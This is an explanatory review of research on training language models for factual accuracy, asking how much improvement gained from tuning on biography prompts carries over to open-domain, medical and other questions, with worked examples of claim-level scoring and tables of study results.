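# Transfer of factuality training from biographies to open-domain questions

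## What are biography prompts, claim verifiers and open-domain factuality benchmarks?

Factuality training is a family of methods for getting large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to state fewer falsehoods. These models answer questions in fluent paragraphs that mix true statements with false or unsupported ones, which researchers call hallucinations. An answer of several paragraphs can contain thirty or forty separate statements, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong the way a one-word answer can. Anyone training a model for accuracy therefore first needs a way to grade each statement. Since 2023 researchers have built automatic graders that do this and trained models to favour the answers that score well.

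Much of the early work used a single task, in which the model writes a short biography of a named person. Chatbot users mostly want other things. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists travel itineraries, medical questions and recipes as the most common factual requests in its collection of users' prompts. The practical value of biography training therefore depends on transfer, meaning improvement on questions unlike those in the training set. A model that trains on biographies of 300 people and then writes more accurate biographies of 60 others has learned something general, but this is an in-domain test because only the names are new. Testing transfer requires out-of-domain questions, such as ones about tenancy law or the history of coffee.

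### From claims to a score

A claim verifier is a program that splits an answer into single claims and checks each against retrieved evidence. Language models usually do both the splitting and the judging. Take an invented botanist, Ilse Varnholt, and suppose a model answers a request for her biography with two sentences:

> Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist, born in Aarhus in 1891. She taught in Copenhagen, described forty species of moss and won a gold medal in 1932.

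The verifier turns this into eight claims: Varnholt was Danish; she was a botanist; she was born in Aarhus; she was born in 1891; she taught in Copenhagen; she described forty species of moss; she won a gold medal; she won it in 1932. Suppose her reference page confirms the first six and never mentions a medal. With S supported claims out of T claims in total, factual precision is

P = S / T = 6 / 8 = 0.75

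and the hallucination rate, one minus precision, is 0.25. The medal costs the answer twice, because the splitter made one claim of the prize and another of its date. A coarser splitter would have found seven claims and a precision of 0.86.

Precision has an obvious loophole. An answer that reads "Varnholt was a botanist" and stops there has a precision of 1. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, acknowledged this when they introduced the first widely used biography scorer, and advised others to report the number of facts and the rate of abstention (declining to answer) next to it. A later remedy, F1@K, adds a rough measure of recall. It sets a target of K claims for a full answer, counts recall as the share of that target which the supported claims fill, and caps it at 1:

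R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set at 10, the Varnholt biography has a recall of 0.6 and an F1@10 of 0.67. The one-claim answer has perfect precision but scores only 0.18. A much longer biography with 30 supported claims out of 40 has the same precision as the original but scores 0.86, because its recall is 1. Recall is capped at that value, so the last 20 supported claims add nothing to it.

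The right K for an open question is unknown, so researchers estimate it. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, used the median number of claims across all the models they tested, calculated separately for each kind of prompt. The medians were 32 for one set of encyclopaedic questions, 26 for biographies and 11 for general chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. Other work fixes K at 100, which would lower the Varnholt biography's F1 from 0.67 to 0.11. F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if K is the same. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, dropped K as semi-arbitrary and report precision alongside the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level.

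The FActScore formula averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so abstention needs separate treatment. Among the 15 models that Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4%, but answered only 73% of the prompts. When the researchers gave zero to every abstention and to every answer with any wrong claim, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest.

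### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, by Min and colleagues, breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. By design, a fact counts as supported if Wikipedia supports it, whether or not it is true. Human annotators first checked biographies by hand, at about $4 each, and found precisions of 42.5% for InstructGPT and 58.3% for ChatGPT. An automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each model, though they were less reliable on individual facts. The method assumes that the facts are beyond debate and equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies but not for a good deal of other writing.

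In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), the F1@K metric and LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. SAFE replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, so it can check claims about subjects without an encyclopaedia page. It also adds two steps after splitting a response into claims. It rewrites vague references, such as replacing "he" with a name, and discards claims that it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

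Song and colleagues found that SAFE still extracted too many claims from ordinary prose, drawing them from opinions, personal anecdotes and trivia, such as "3.2 is a number". Their scorer, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. VeriScore processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It then uses each claim as a Google query and checks the claim against up to ten results. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

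VeriScore labels each claim supported or unsupported, and "unsupported" includes claims that the search results neither support nor contradict. When annotators labelled 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. A hallucination rate from VeriScore therefore mostly measures how often the search found no adequate evidence for a claim. VeriScore remains a standard tool, and *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model. All three scorers make errors, and they can credit a true claim that has nothing to do with the question, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found.

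### Why biographies became the usual training task

Biographies are convenient for generating prompts and checking the answers. A researcher can produce as many prompts as they want from one template and a list of names. Each prompt is about one person, and if that person has a Wikipedia page, the evidence for most claims is on a page whose title is already known. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built their dataset this way in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It covers 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, with prompts such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft.

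Claims in biographies are also easy to separate and check. Song and colleagues compared samples of 200 claims, which averaged 7 words in biographies and 12 in answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Longer claims tend to assert a connection, for instance that one event set a precedent for another, and a search snippet can rarely confirm or refute such a connection. Biographies contain about two verifiable claims per sentence, compared with 0.9 in answers to general chatbot prompts and almost none in short stories.

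Some answers have to do more than state facts accurately. A recipe has to work and a story has to entertain, and rewarding accuracy can conflict with either aim. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used biographies for a pilot study before turning to general instructions, because factuality could be the sole focus there. Biographies still vary considerably in difficulty, since their subjects range from famous to obscure. In the annotations by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Training on both kinds of people gives a model practice near the limits of what it knows, and one might hope that what it learns there generalizes.

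There is some reason to doubt that factuality training on biographies transfers well to open-domain questions. Song and colleagues scored 16 models on several kinds of prompt and found that success on one kind did not reliably predict success on another. A small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, slightly outscored Claude 3 Sonnet on the explanation questions, 57.9 to 56.2, but trailed it on biographies, 14.1 to 37.6. Because the study compares different models rather than the same model before and after training, it makes weak transfer plausible but does not measure it.

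### How scores become training: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning, although factuality papers often classify it as offline reinforcement learning. To use it with a claim verifier, researchers have the model write several answers to each prompt, score them all, and label the more accurate answer in a pair as the better one. Tian and colleagues took ten biographies per person and kept every pair with unequal scores, up to 45 pairs per person. Training then reduces the loss −log σ(β[d(better) − d(worse)]), where d(y) is the logarithm of how much likelier answer y has become since training began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift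 from its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. In the usual offline form, the verifier scores all the answers before training begins. The pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so they may resemble its current writing less and less.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of online reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, keeps writing new answers and learns from their scores immediately. The policy writes a small group of answers to each prompt, and the verifier scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If precision is the only reward and four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The update then makes the words of the first answer more likely and those of the last two less likely,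 within a limit on the size of each step. Speed was long an obstacle, because every new answer needs a score before training can proceed. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so scoring four answers to each of 4,000 prompts one after another would take about 22 days. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running VeriScore's steps in parallel.

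Neither method needs a human-written model answer, so researchers can choose the training prompt distribution, which is the mix of questions the model trains on, as long as the verifier can handle the subject. Biographies are only one option.

### What the test sets contain

Seven test sets recur in this literature, and they differ most in where their wording comes from. Min and colleagues built the Biography set by inserting each of 183 names from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into the same sentence. They used another 500 names for automatic scoring.

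FactBench is a set of 1,000 prompts written by real users. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues drew them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, keeping first messages that were clear, of general interest and verifiable. From about 4,200 candidates, they selected the prompts whose recorded answers contained the most unsupported or undecidable material, so the set is more troublesome than a typical sample of questions. It has three tiers, with 532 hard prompts, 332 moderate and 136 easy.

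Alpaca-Fact consists of 241 prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe AlpacaEval's 805 prompts as real-world instructions from various users, and Lin and colleagues had a language model pick out the 241 that call for factual answers. For FAVA, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) collected 200 queries in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. They took 50 each from two existing prompt collections, Open Assistant and No Robots, wrote 50 themselves, and made 50 by filling a template from a database. Later training studies use 141 of the 200.

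WildHallucinations uses entities from user conversations, but not the users' own questions. Zhao and colleagues extracted 7,917 names of people, places, products and other entities from WildChat, a large collection of such conversations, and used the same question wording for each. The set still covers subjects that biography training leaves out, since 52% of the entities have no Wikipedia page.

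Language models wrote the other two sets. GPT-4 produced all of LongFact. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write questions from Wikipedia titles and kept those that Llama models answered with less than 60% precision. Then 39 paid annotators revised or rejected each remaining question. The paper also points out flaws in the older sets. One LongFact prompt asks about the role of the United States in a treaty of 1494, before the country existed, and 16% of FactBench's hard prompts ask for opinions, which lowers measured precision because no evidence can support the answer.

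| Test set | Size | Origin of the wording | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 183, plus 500 for automatic scoring | Fixed template | Tell me a bio of [name] |
| LongFact | 2,280; training studies often use 250 | GPT-4 | Can you provide an overview of the International Monetary Fund? |
| FAVA | 200; training studies often use 141 | Mixed: existing prompt collections, researchers, template | How long was the Revolutionary War? |
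| Alpaca-Fact | 241 | User instructions, selected by a model | What are the names of some famous actors that started their careers on Broadway? |
| FactBench | 1,000, of which 532 hard | Real users | What are the strongest countries in Civilization 5? |
| FACTORY | 10,156; hard split of 421 | Language models, with human revision | Explain the legal framework established by the Protection from Eviction Act 1977 … |
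| WildHallucinations | 7,917 | Fixed template around entities from user chats | In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]? |

Baseline precision also varies widely across the sets. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in these experiments, before any factuality training. Its precision was 60.0% on LongFact, 53.3% on hard FactBench prompts, 25.9% on Biography and 22.2% on the hard split of FACTORY. A gain of ten percentage points would therefore remove a quarter of the errors on LongFact but less than a seventh of those on Biography.

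WildHallucinations is a fairly close test for a model trained only on biographies, because its prompts make the same kind of request about new kinds of entity. LongFact includes questions about concepts and events as well as single entities. FactBench questions differ from biography prompts in subject, phrasing and often purpose. Many studies instead train on a broad mix of prompts and use Biography as one of the tests. A gain on Biography in these studies shows that broad training helps with biographies, but it doesn't show how training on biographies affects other questions.

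## Do models tuned only on biographies answer open-ended questions more accurately?

The evidence so far suggests that tuning only on biographies makes answers to open-ended questions slightly more accurate. Two studies trained models on biographies alone and then tested them on other questions that called for long answers. Factual precision usually rose by one to three percentage points, well below the typical gain on biographies. Results on short questions were worse, and some models lost much of their accuracy on them. Both studies used offline preference tuning on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how online reinforcement learning would affect a current model.

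### Long answers on other subjects

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, ran the cleaner and larger test. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write several biographies of each person drawn from a list of popular celebrities. They scored the biographies with FActScore and made a training pair from any two biographies of the same person with different scores. This gave 2,730 pairs for Llama-2 and 2,777 for Llama-3, and the main experiment used no other training data.

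The researchers trained each model separately with five offline methods. One was DPO. The others use the same kind of data but a different loss:

- RSO, in the simplified form used here, swaps DPO's smooth loss for one that reaches zero once the better answer is far enough ahead.
- IPO pulls the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target, to limit overfitting.
- CPO drops the comparison with the starting model and adds a term for imitating the better answer.
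- KTO treats each answer as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing the two directly.

The in-domain test had 44 biography prompts. The out-of-domain tests had 100 open-ended prompts from FAVA, 986 questions that contain a false premise, and 946 short questions about particular people and things, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The DPO results below are percentages, showing factual precision for the long answers and accuracy for the short ones.

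| Test | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.11 | 87.35 | 86.37 | 91.94 |
| FAVA | 60.37 | 62.37 | 69.14 | 72.32 |
| False-premise questions | 22.99 | 36.18 | 82.91 | 56.01 |
| Short questions | 68.09 | 65.11 | 74.29 | 70.21 |

Both models improved on FAVA, the test here that comes closest to ordinary open-ended questions. The gap between biographies and FAVA looks wider when measured by errors. Llama-3's hallucination rate fell by 41% on biographies and by 10% on FAVA, and Llama-2's fell by 29% and 5%. Neither model improved by writing less. Llama-3's average FAVA answer rose from 27.0 supported claims to 29.2, while its unsupported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.8.

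A gain of two or three points on 100 prompts could be luck. If precision varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of two points. Using the same prompts before and after training removes some of that noise. Yuan and colleagues reported no confidence intervals, but precision on FAVA rose in nine of the ten runs, and the exception, Llama-3 trained with IPO, also got worse at biographies. The ten runs aren't independent, because they share their test prompts and much of their training data, but together they still make a small real gain more likely than no gain.

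FAVA is also fairly similar to biographies. In the example Yuan and colleagues gave, the model has to explain the company Hypermarcas and include its industry and key person, which is close to writing a company's biography.

Medical questions differ more from biographies. In the 2024 conference version of their FactTune paper, Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on biographies of 288 people and tested it on questions about 100 medical conditions, such as the common symptoms of a stroke. They also trained it on medical questions and tested it on biographies. Because they had trained the same model on each domain directly, their results show how much of the gain from direct training remains when the model is trained on the other domain instead. The FAVA results don't allow this comparison.

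| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 61.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 33% |
| Biographies | 77.4% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 47% |

Biography training raised precision on medical questions by 1.6 points, about a third of the 4.8-point gain from medical training. Both gains are small, so a slightly different set of test questions could easily change that ratio. The claim counts are less encouraging than the precision. After biography training, the average medical answer contained more correct and relevant claims (11.56, up from 9.61), but the number of incorrect claims barely changed, from 6.69 to 6.66. Training on medical questions did reduce errors in biographies, from 6.30 per answer to 5.45.

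Tian and colleagues concluded that factuality tuning generalizes across datasets, and the direction of their results supports this. Their better-known medical result, a rise in Llama-2's precision from 62.7% to 80.9%, came from a model trained on medical questions, so it is not evidence about transfer. The experiment that swapped the training sets does not appear in the November 2023 preprint, which is the version Yuan and colleagues cited. This may be why they wrote that earlier work had tested mainly in-domain.

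### Short questions and false premises

A false-premise question is based on a false assumption. For example, one of the 986 questions asks why Albert Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. He received the 1921 prize, and a good answer points this out.

On false-premise questions, all five training methods improved Llama-2, from 23% to between 34% and 44%, but four of the five made Llama-3 worse. RSO lowered Llama-3's score from 83% to 47%, while IPO raised it by about three points. Yuan and colleagues summarized their results as a decrease on these questions, but that describes only Llama-3.

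The most likely reason, though nobody has tested it, is that biography pairs don't teach the model to handle false premises. Every prompt names a real and famous person, so the model never has to correct the questioner. Training can then disrupt whatever habit the model already had. Llama-3 had more room to decline because it was good at spotting false premises, whereas Llama-2 was already bad at it.

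Accuracy on the 946 ordinary short questions fell in all ten runs, even though many of the questions were about celebrities, whom the models had been trained to write about more accurately. The losses ranged from a third of a point (Llama-3 with KTO) to 18 points (Llama-3 with IPO), and DPO lowered accuracy by three or four points.

The paper's introduction gives the maximum drop in performance as 8.47%, which matches the fall in Llama-3's average over all four tests under RSO, from 78.18 to 69.71. That average includes biographies, where the model had improved, so it understates the average loss on the other three tests. On false-premise questions alone, the score in the same run fell by 35.65 points.

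Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, also found little benefit away from the training task. They applied FactTune to two other chat models, Qwen2-7B and Baichuan1, and ran seven benchmarks, most of them short factual questions, multiple choice or true-or-false judgments. The average over six of them, excluding a helpfulness test scored by win rate, rose 0.24 points for Qwen2 and fell 0.66 for Baichuan1. Qwen2 improved on two sets of questions designed to trip models up, from 52.8% to 54.5% and from 46.4% to 50.4%, but stayed level on plain factual questions. Baichuan1 improved by two points on the plain questions but fell from 5.03 to 4.29 out of 10 on a broad test of writing, reasoning and other skills. FactTune's original settings include medical questions as well as biographies, so these results may not reflect tuning on biographies alone. The study also doesn't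 measure the precision of long answers.

### Under-alignment, and where it doesn't fit

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for why a model learns so little that it can use outside biographies. Under-alignment means that training barely changes the model's behaviour on other topics. Over-alignment means that the model has picked up incidental features of the training pairs and applies them where they do harm, for example by answering a question about Einstein's contributions with vague praise. An under-aligned model needs stronger factuality training, while an over-aligned one needs cleaner training pairs.

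They tried to tell the two apart by counting changed words:

1. The trained model writes an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. At each position, the researchers give the untrained model the same text up to that point and look at how it ranks the token that the trained model chose.
3. If the untrained model ranks that token lower than the trained model does, the token counts as shifted.

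The trained model might write "She taught in Copenhagen" about the invented botanist from the previous section. If the untrained model also ranks "Copenhagen" first after "She taught in", training has not changed its rank. If the untrained model ranks "Aarhus" first and "Copenhagen" third, training has moved "Copenhagen" up two places.

Yuan and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2 and found roughly a third as many shifted tokens on FAVA as on biographies. They concluded that under-alignment was the main cause of the poor results. This is plausible for FAVA because accuracy also rose less there. Under DPO, Llama-2's gain on FAVA was 38% of its gain on biographies.

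The diagnosis fits the short questions badly, because a model whose behaviour had hardly changed could not have dropped from 83% to 47% on false premises, or from 74% to 56% on short questions. These are large, harmful changes in behaviour, which is how the paper defines over-alignment. The researchers ran the token test only on biographies and FAVA, and only with Llama-2, so it did not cover the cases that most needed explaining. Token counts are also a poor measure for answers a few words long, where one shifted token can make a right answer wrong.

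When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2 on increasing numbers of biography pairs, precision on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, while accuracy on short questions fell sharply. This suggests that the problem wasn't simply too little training. Wider score gaps within the pairs didn't reliably help either. With DPO, pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2 gave better out-of-domain results than pairs with a larger difference. Yuan and colleagues suggested that training mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, whereas FActScore ranks answers by how well they match Wikipedia.

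Training on biography pairs changes a model's style as well as its accuracy. In their preprint, Tian and colleagues described the trained models' sentences as simpler and less like storytelling, and GPT-4 judged the trained Llama-1 less conversational than the model it started from in 77.5% of 40 comparisons. This change in style is a plausible candidate for over-alignment. Running the token test on the short questions and checking which tokens shifted would help settle whether it is.

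### Adding preferences over single facts

Yuan and colleagues based their method, APEFT, on the under-alignment diagnosis. A preference between two whole biographies doesn't identify which of some forty claims made one of them worse, so they added training pairs that are each about a single fact.

ChatGPT first split the training biographies into single facts. The researchers then repeatedly asked the model being trained whether each fact was true or false. They treated facts it always judged correctly as known and facts it never judged correctly as unknown, and kept only the rest. For each fact they kept, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Each model trained on 2,063 of these pairs in addition to its biography pairs. The facts still came from biographies, so only the form of the question was new.

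The paper reports an average improvement of 3.45% across in-domain and out-of-domain tests. On Llama-3, however, none of that came from open-ended answers.

| Llama-3-8B | FAVA, biography pairs only | FAVA, single facts added | False premises, biography pairs only | False premises, single facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.32 | 69.49 | 56.01 | 67.30 |
| IPO | 68.11 | 65.27 | 85.76 | 95.99 |
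| KTO | 69.24 | 64.73 | 65.93 | 96.80 |
| CPO | 71.43 | 69.58 | 59.92 | 92.41 |
| RSO | 70.93 | 69.40 | 47.26 | 71.20 |

The untrained Llama-3 scored 69.14 on FAVA. With single facts added, three of the methods scored within half a point of that and two scored about four points lower, erasing any gains from biography training on open-ended questions. The answers also became less detailed. Under DPO, the number of supported claims per FAVA answer fell from 29.2 to 25.4, while the number of unsupported claims barely changed.

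Accuracy on false-premise questions and short questions rose under all five methods. This makes sense, since answering a false-premise question largely involves deciding whether one statement is true. The new pairs seem to have given the models direct practice for the short tests, and it's doubtful that they taught a general awareness of facts.

Llama-2 again behaved differently. When the researchers added single facts, its FAVA precision rose by 1.3 to 3.6 points under every method, as their theory predicts. I hesitate to favor either model's result, but the remedy failed on the newer, stronger model.

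A control experiment weakens the theory further. The researchers replaced the facts from the biographies with quiz questions about the same celebrities, and reported that these helped short answers more and long answers less. But on Llama-3's FAVA answers, the quiz questions did better than the biography facts under four of the five methods.

### Saying less about obscure people

Biography training might teach models when to hold back, a skill that would transfer to other questions more readily than facts about celebrities. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2024) gives the best evidence that models learn this, at least within biographies.

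The claim verifier, FenCE, writes a short critique with each verdict. The model being trained wrote several biographies of each person, and FenCE checked every claim against a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's database of entities. When a claim failed, the researchers asked the model, without showing it any sources, whether the claim was factual. If it answered "unknown", they had the claim deleted to avoid training the model on facts it barely knew, which earlier research had linked to more hallucination. Otherwise, the model used the critique to correct the claim. The model then learned from the best versions, first by imitation and later through DPO.

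Xie and colleagues trained on biographies of 400 people and tested on 100 others. Llama-3-8B's precision rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Supported claims per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and unsupported claims fell from 17.2 to 10.8. FactTune, which they retrained for comparison, reached 58.5% precision. Their model wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. It also declined more often when it didn't recognize a name, but almost never declined for well-known people.

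These results are all in-domain. The paper also reports a gain from 58.9% to 67.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That gain is in-domain too, because the researchers trained on 114 TruthfulQA questions, three from each of its 38 categories, and tested on the remaining 703. They reported no test of a biography-trained model on other subjects.

A model that learns to hold back on biographies may not do so on open-ended questions, although it seems like the habit should carry over. A biography prompt contains little more than a name, and an unfamiliar name is an obvious warning. A question about tenancy law or the history of coffee may contain only familiar words and still require facts the model hasn't learned, so a model that learned to be careful around unfamiliar names would get no warning.

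### Newer models and methods

The cross-domain results above come from Llama-2 and Llama-3, and Tian and colleagues noted that they tested only seven-billion-parameter models. A stronger model makes fewer errors before tuning and may be better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. This could make transfer easier or leave less room for improvement, but neither study's results show which.

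More recent work has mostly addressed other questions. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) presents supervised training that lets users request a level of factual precision. It trains on 3,302 examples about 500 subjects and tests on biographies of 183 others, so this is another in-domain test. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) covers plots and medical terms as well as biographies, so it belongs with the evidence on other kinds of entity. FLAME is also an offline method, but its main training used general instructions. Chen and colleagues used biographies as one of six test sets in their online experiments.

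Independent checks haven't covered this question either. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five factuality methods in October 2026, but not FactTune, FenCE or APEFT. The estimate that a third of the gain carries over from biographies to medical questions is still based on one training run and 100 test questions.

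## How much of the gain carries over to other kinds of entity?

Biography training improves precision on film plots and medical terms by between half and four-fifths as much as direct training does. This estimate comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, in which Newman and colleagues trained models on biographies, plots or medical terms and tested them on all three. The share is higher than the one-third found in the FactTune experiment on medical questions, but much of the carried-over gain probably comes from shorter answers. The habit of declining to answer about unfamiliar subjects hardly carried over from biographies.

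### Training on a model's own claims

Newman and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. There are no preference pairs and no reward, so the results are only an indirect guide to DPO or reinforcement learning. The examples came from the model itself. For each person, title or medical term, the researchers went through four steps:

1. The model wrote ten answers.
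2. A language model split each answer into single claims.
3. A filter removed the claims that it classified as unsupported.
4. A language model merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remained, a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [entity]" took the answer's place.

The study compared two filters. The external filter was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that compares each claim with the subject's Wikipedia page. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true. The probe was trained on MiniCheck's verdicts on a separate set of subjects, so it isn't fully independent of Wikipedia, but it needs no reference page once trained.

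The probe let through more errors than the external filter, and about 14% of the claims it kept in Mistral-7B's biographies had no support on the person's Wikipedia page. Training on the probe's selection still produced more accurate models, with 76.6% precision on new biographies against 69.5% for the external filter. Training on Wikipedia text itself gave only 54.9%. Newman and colleagues think that true but unfamiliar claims in the training data make a model more likely to state things it hasn't learned.

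The training sets covered 7,207 people, 2,257 books and films, and 500 medical terms. The test sets covered 932, 301 and 100, respectively. The cross-domain tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and each trained model's score is an average over three runs. MiniCheck also graded the test answers. Its grades matched human labels on 83% of biography claims, compared with 84% for GPT-4o.

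### The share of gain retained

Let U be the untrained model's precision in some domain, C its precision after training on another domain, and D its precision after training on the tested domain itself. Then

share of gain retained = (C − U) / (D − U)

Untrained Mistral had a precision of 13.6% on plots. Biography training with the probe filter raised this to 59.7%, and plot training raised it to 70.9%. Biography training therefore produced 80% of the gain from plot training (46.1 of 57.3 points). On medical terms, precision was 34.6% before training, 53.6% after biography training and 68.8% after training on medical terms, so biography training produced 56% of the gain (19.0 of 34.2 points). The table lists every pairing under the probe filter.

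| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral precision | Share retained | Llama-2 precision | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nothing | 29.6% | | 31.6% | |
| Biographies | Biographies | 76.6% | | 65.9% | |
| Biographies | Plots | 68.6% | 83% | 55.2% | 69% |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 56.8% | 58% | 49.2% | 51% |
| Plots | Nothing | 13.6% | | 47.4% | |
| Plots | Plots | 70.9% | | 59.2% | |
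| Plots | Biographies | 59.7% | 80% | 53.2% | 49% |
| Plots | Medical terms | 54.1% | 71% | 46.4% | −8% |
| Medical terms | Nothing | 34.6% | | 33.2% | |
| Medical terms | Medical terms | 68.8% | | 65.1% | |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 53.6% | 56% | 49.2% | 50% |
| Medical terms | Plots | 52.0% | 51% | 45.2% | 38% |

Eleven of the twelve cross-domain scores were higher than the untrained model's, and the exception, Llama-2 trained on medical terms and tested on plots, was lower by a point. These results are much more consistent than the short-question results from preference tuning. The 80% for Mistral on plots is the least reliable figure for biography training because it depends on an unusually low starting score. If Mistral had started at Llama-2's 47.4% and had the same two scores after training, that share would have been 52%.

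Biographies weren't an especially good source of transfer either. The share of the gain that carried over from plot training to biographies was at least as large as the share that carried over from biography training to plots.

Most of the probe's advantage over the external filter did not carry over to other kinds of entity. On new biographies, the advantage was 7.1 points for Mistral and 5.4 for Llama-2. When the same biography-trained models wrote about plots and medical terms, it was between 0.1 and 1.3 points. A better filter for biographies may therefore help little with other subjects.

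### Shorter answers

Precision rises when a model drops its riskier claims, and these models dropped many of them. Newman and colleagues count all claims in an answer, supported or not. Multiplying that count by precision gives roughly the number of supported claims, shown here before and after biography training with the probe filter.

| Tested on | Model | All claims, before | All claims, after | Supported, before | Supported, after |
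|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 63.1 | 10.5 | 19 | 8 |
| Biographies | Llama-2 | 78.1 | 12.7 | 25 | 8 |
| Plots | Mistral | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1 | 6 |
| Plots | Llama-2 | 21.1 | 12.8 | 10 | 7 |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 66.4 | 23.9 | 23 | 13 |
| Medical terms | Llama-2 | 68.3 | 28.2 | 23 | 14 |

Mistral's plot summaries improved without getting shorter. In every other case, the outputs lost true claims along with false ones. In the FactTune experiment, by contrast, biography training increased the number of correct claims per medical answer from the same Llama-2 chat model. Because the gain here comes partly from dropping claims, the shares of gain retained in the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

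To separate accuracy from brevity, the researchers ran a control with a filter that kept as many claims as the other filters but chose them at random. This raised Mistral's precision on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the gain from the probe filter. The random filter accounted for two-thirds of Mistral's gain on plots and a fifth on medical terms. For Llama-2, it accounted for between a quarter and a third of the gain in each domain. Both choosing the right claims and writing fewer of them therefore contributed to the improvement.

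The control was run only in-domain. Nobody trained a model on randomly filtered biographies and tested it on plots, which would show how much of the transfer comes from brevity. A crude substitute is to measure gains from the randomly filtered model for each tested domain instead of from the untrained model. By this measure, biography training retains 40% of the remaining gain on plots and 45% on medical terms for Mistral, and 31% and 33% for Llama-2. These figures are close to FactTune's one-third.

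They are rough partly because Mistral declined 66.5% of the plot prompts after random filtering. This probably left it with the easier titles, which would make the control look better than it was. The control also wasn't entirely independent of accuracy. The other filters determined how many claims it kept for each subject, so people about whom the model had little information got shorter training biographies.

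Training length adds another uncertainty. The researchers matched the number of claims across filters within a domain but not across domains, and they decline to draw strong conclusions about which domain transfers best. Biography-trained Mistral wrote about 10 claims per plot, while plot-trained Mistral wrote 7.7. That difference could explain some of the 11-point gap between them.

Vagueness can raise precision too. Claims that passed the probe tended to be shorter and less specific than those that passed MiniCheck. For example, "His mother remarried", a claim about George Washington, passed only the probe, while a claim naming his birthplace passed only MiniCheck. Two annotators rated the detail of 100 biographies by the trained Mistral on a scale from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy. The average was 0.95, and one of those rated 0 reads "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." That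 sentence contains little that a claim verifier could mark as false. Such vagueness could easily spread to descriptions of plots and medical terms, where it would count as a transferred gain in precision.

### Declining to answer

Abstention carried over much less than precision. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model declined after training with the probe filter, listing Mistral first and Llama-2 second. Before training, both models answered almost every prompt.

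| Trained on | Tested on biographies | Tested on plots | Tested on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.3 / 11.9 | 2.5 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Plots | 44.5 / 44.6 | 32.2 / 7.4 | 0.7 / 0.4 |
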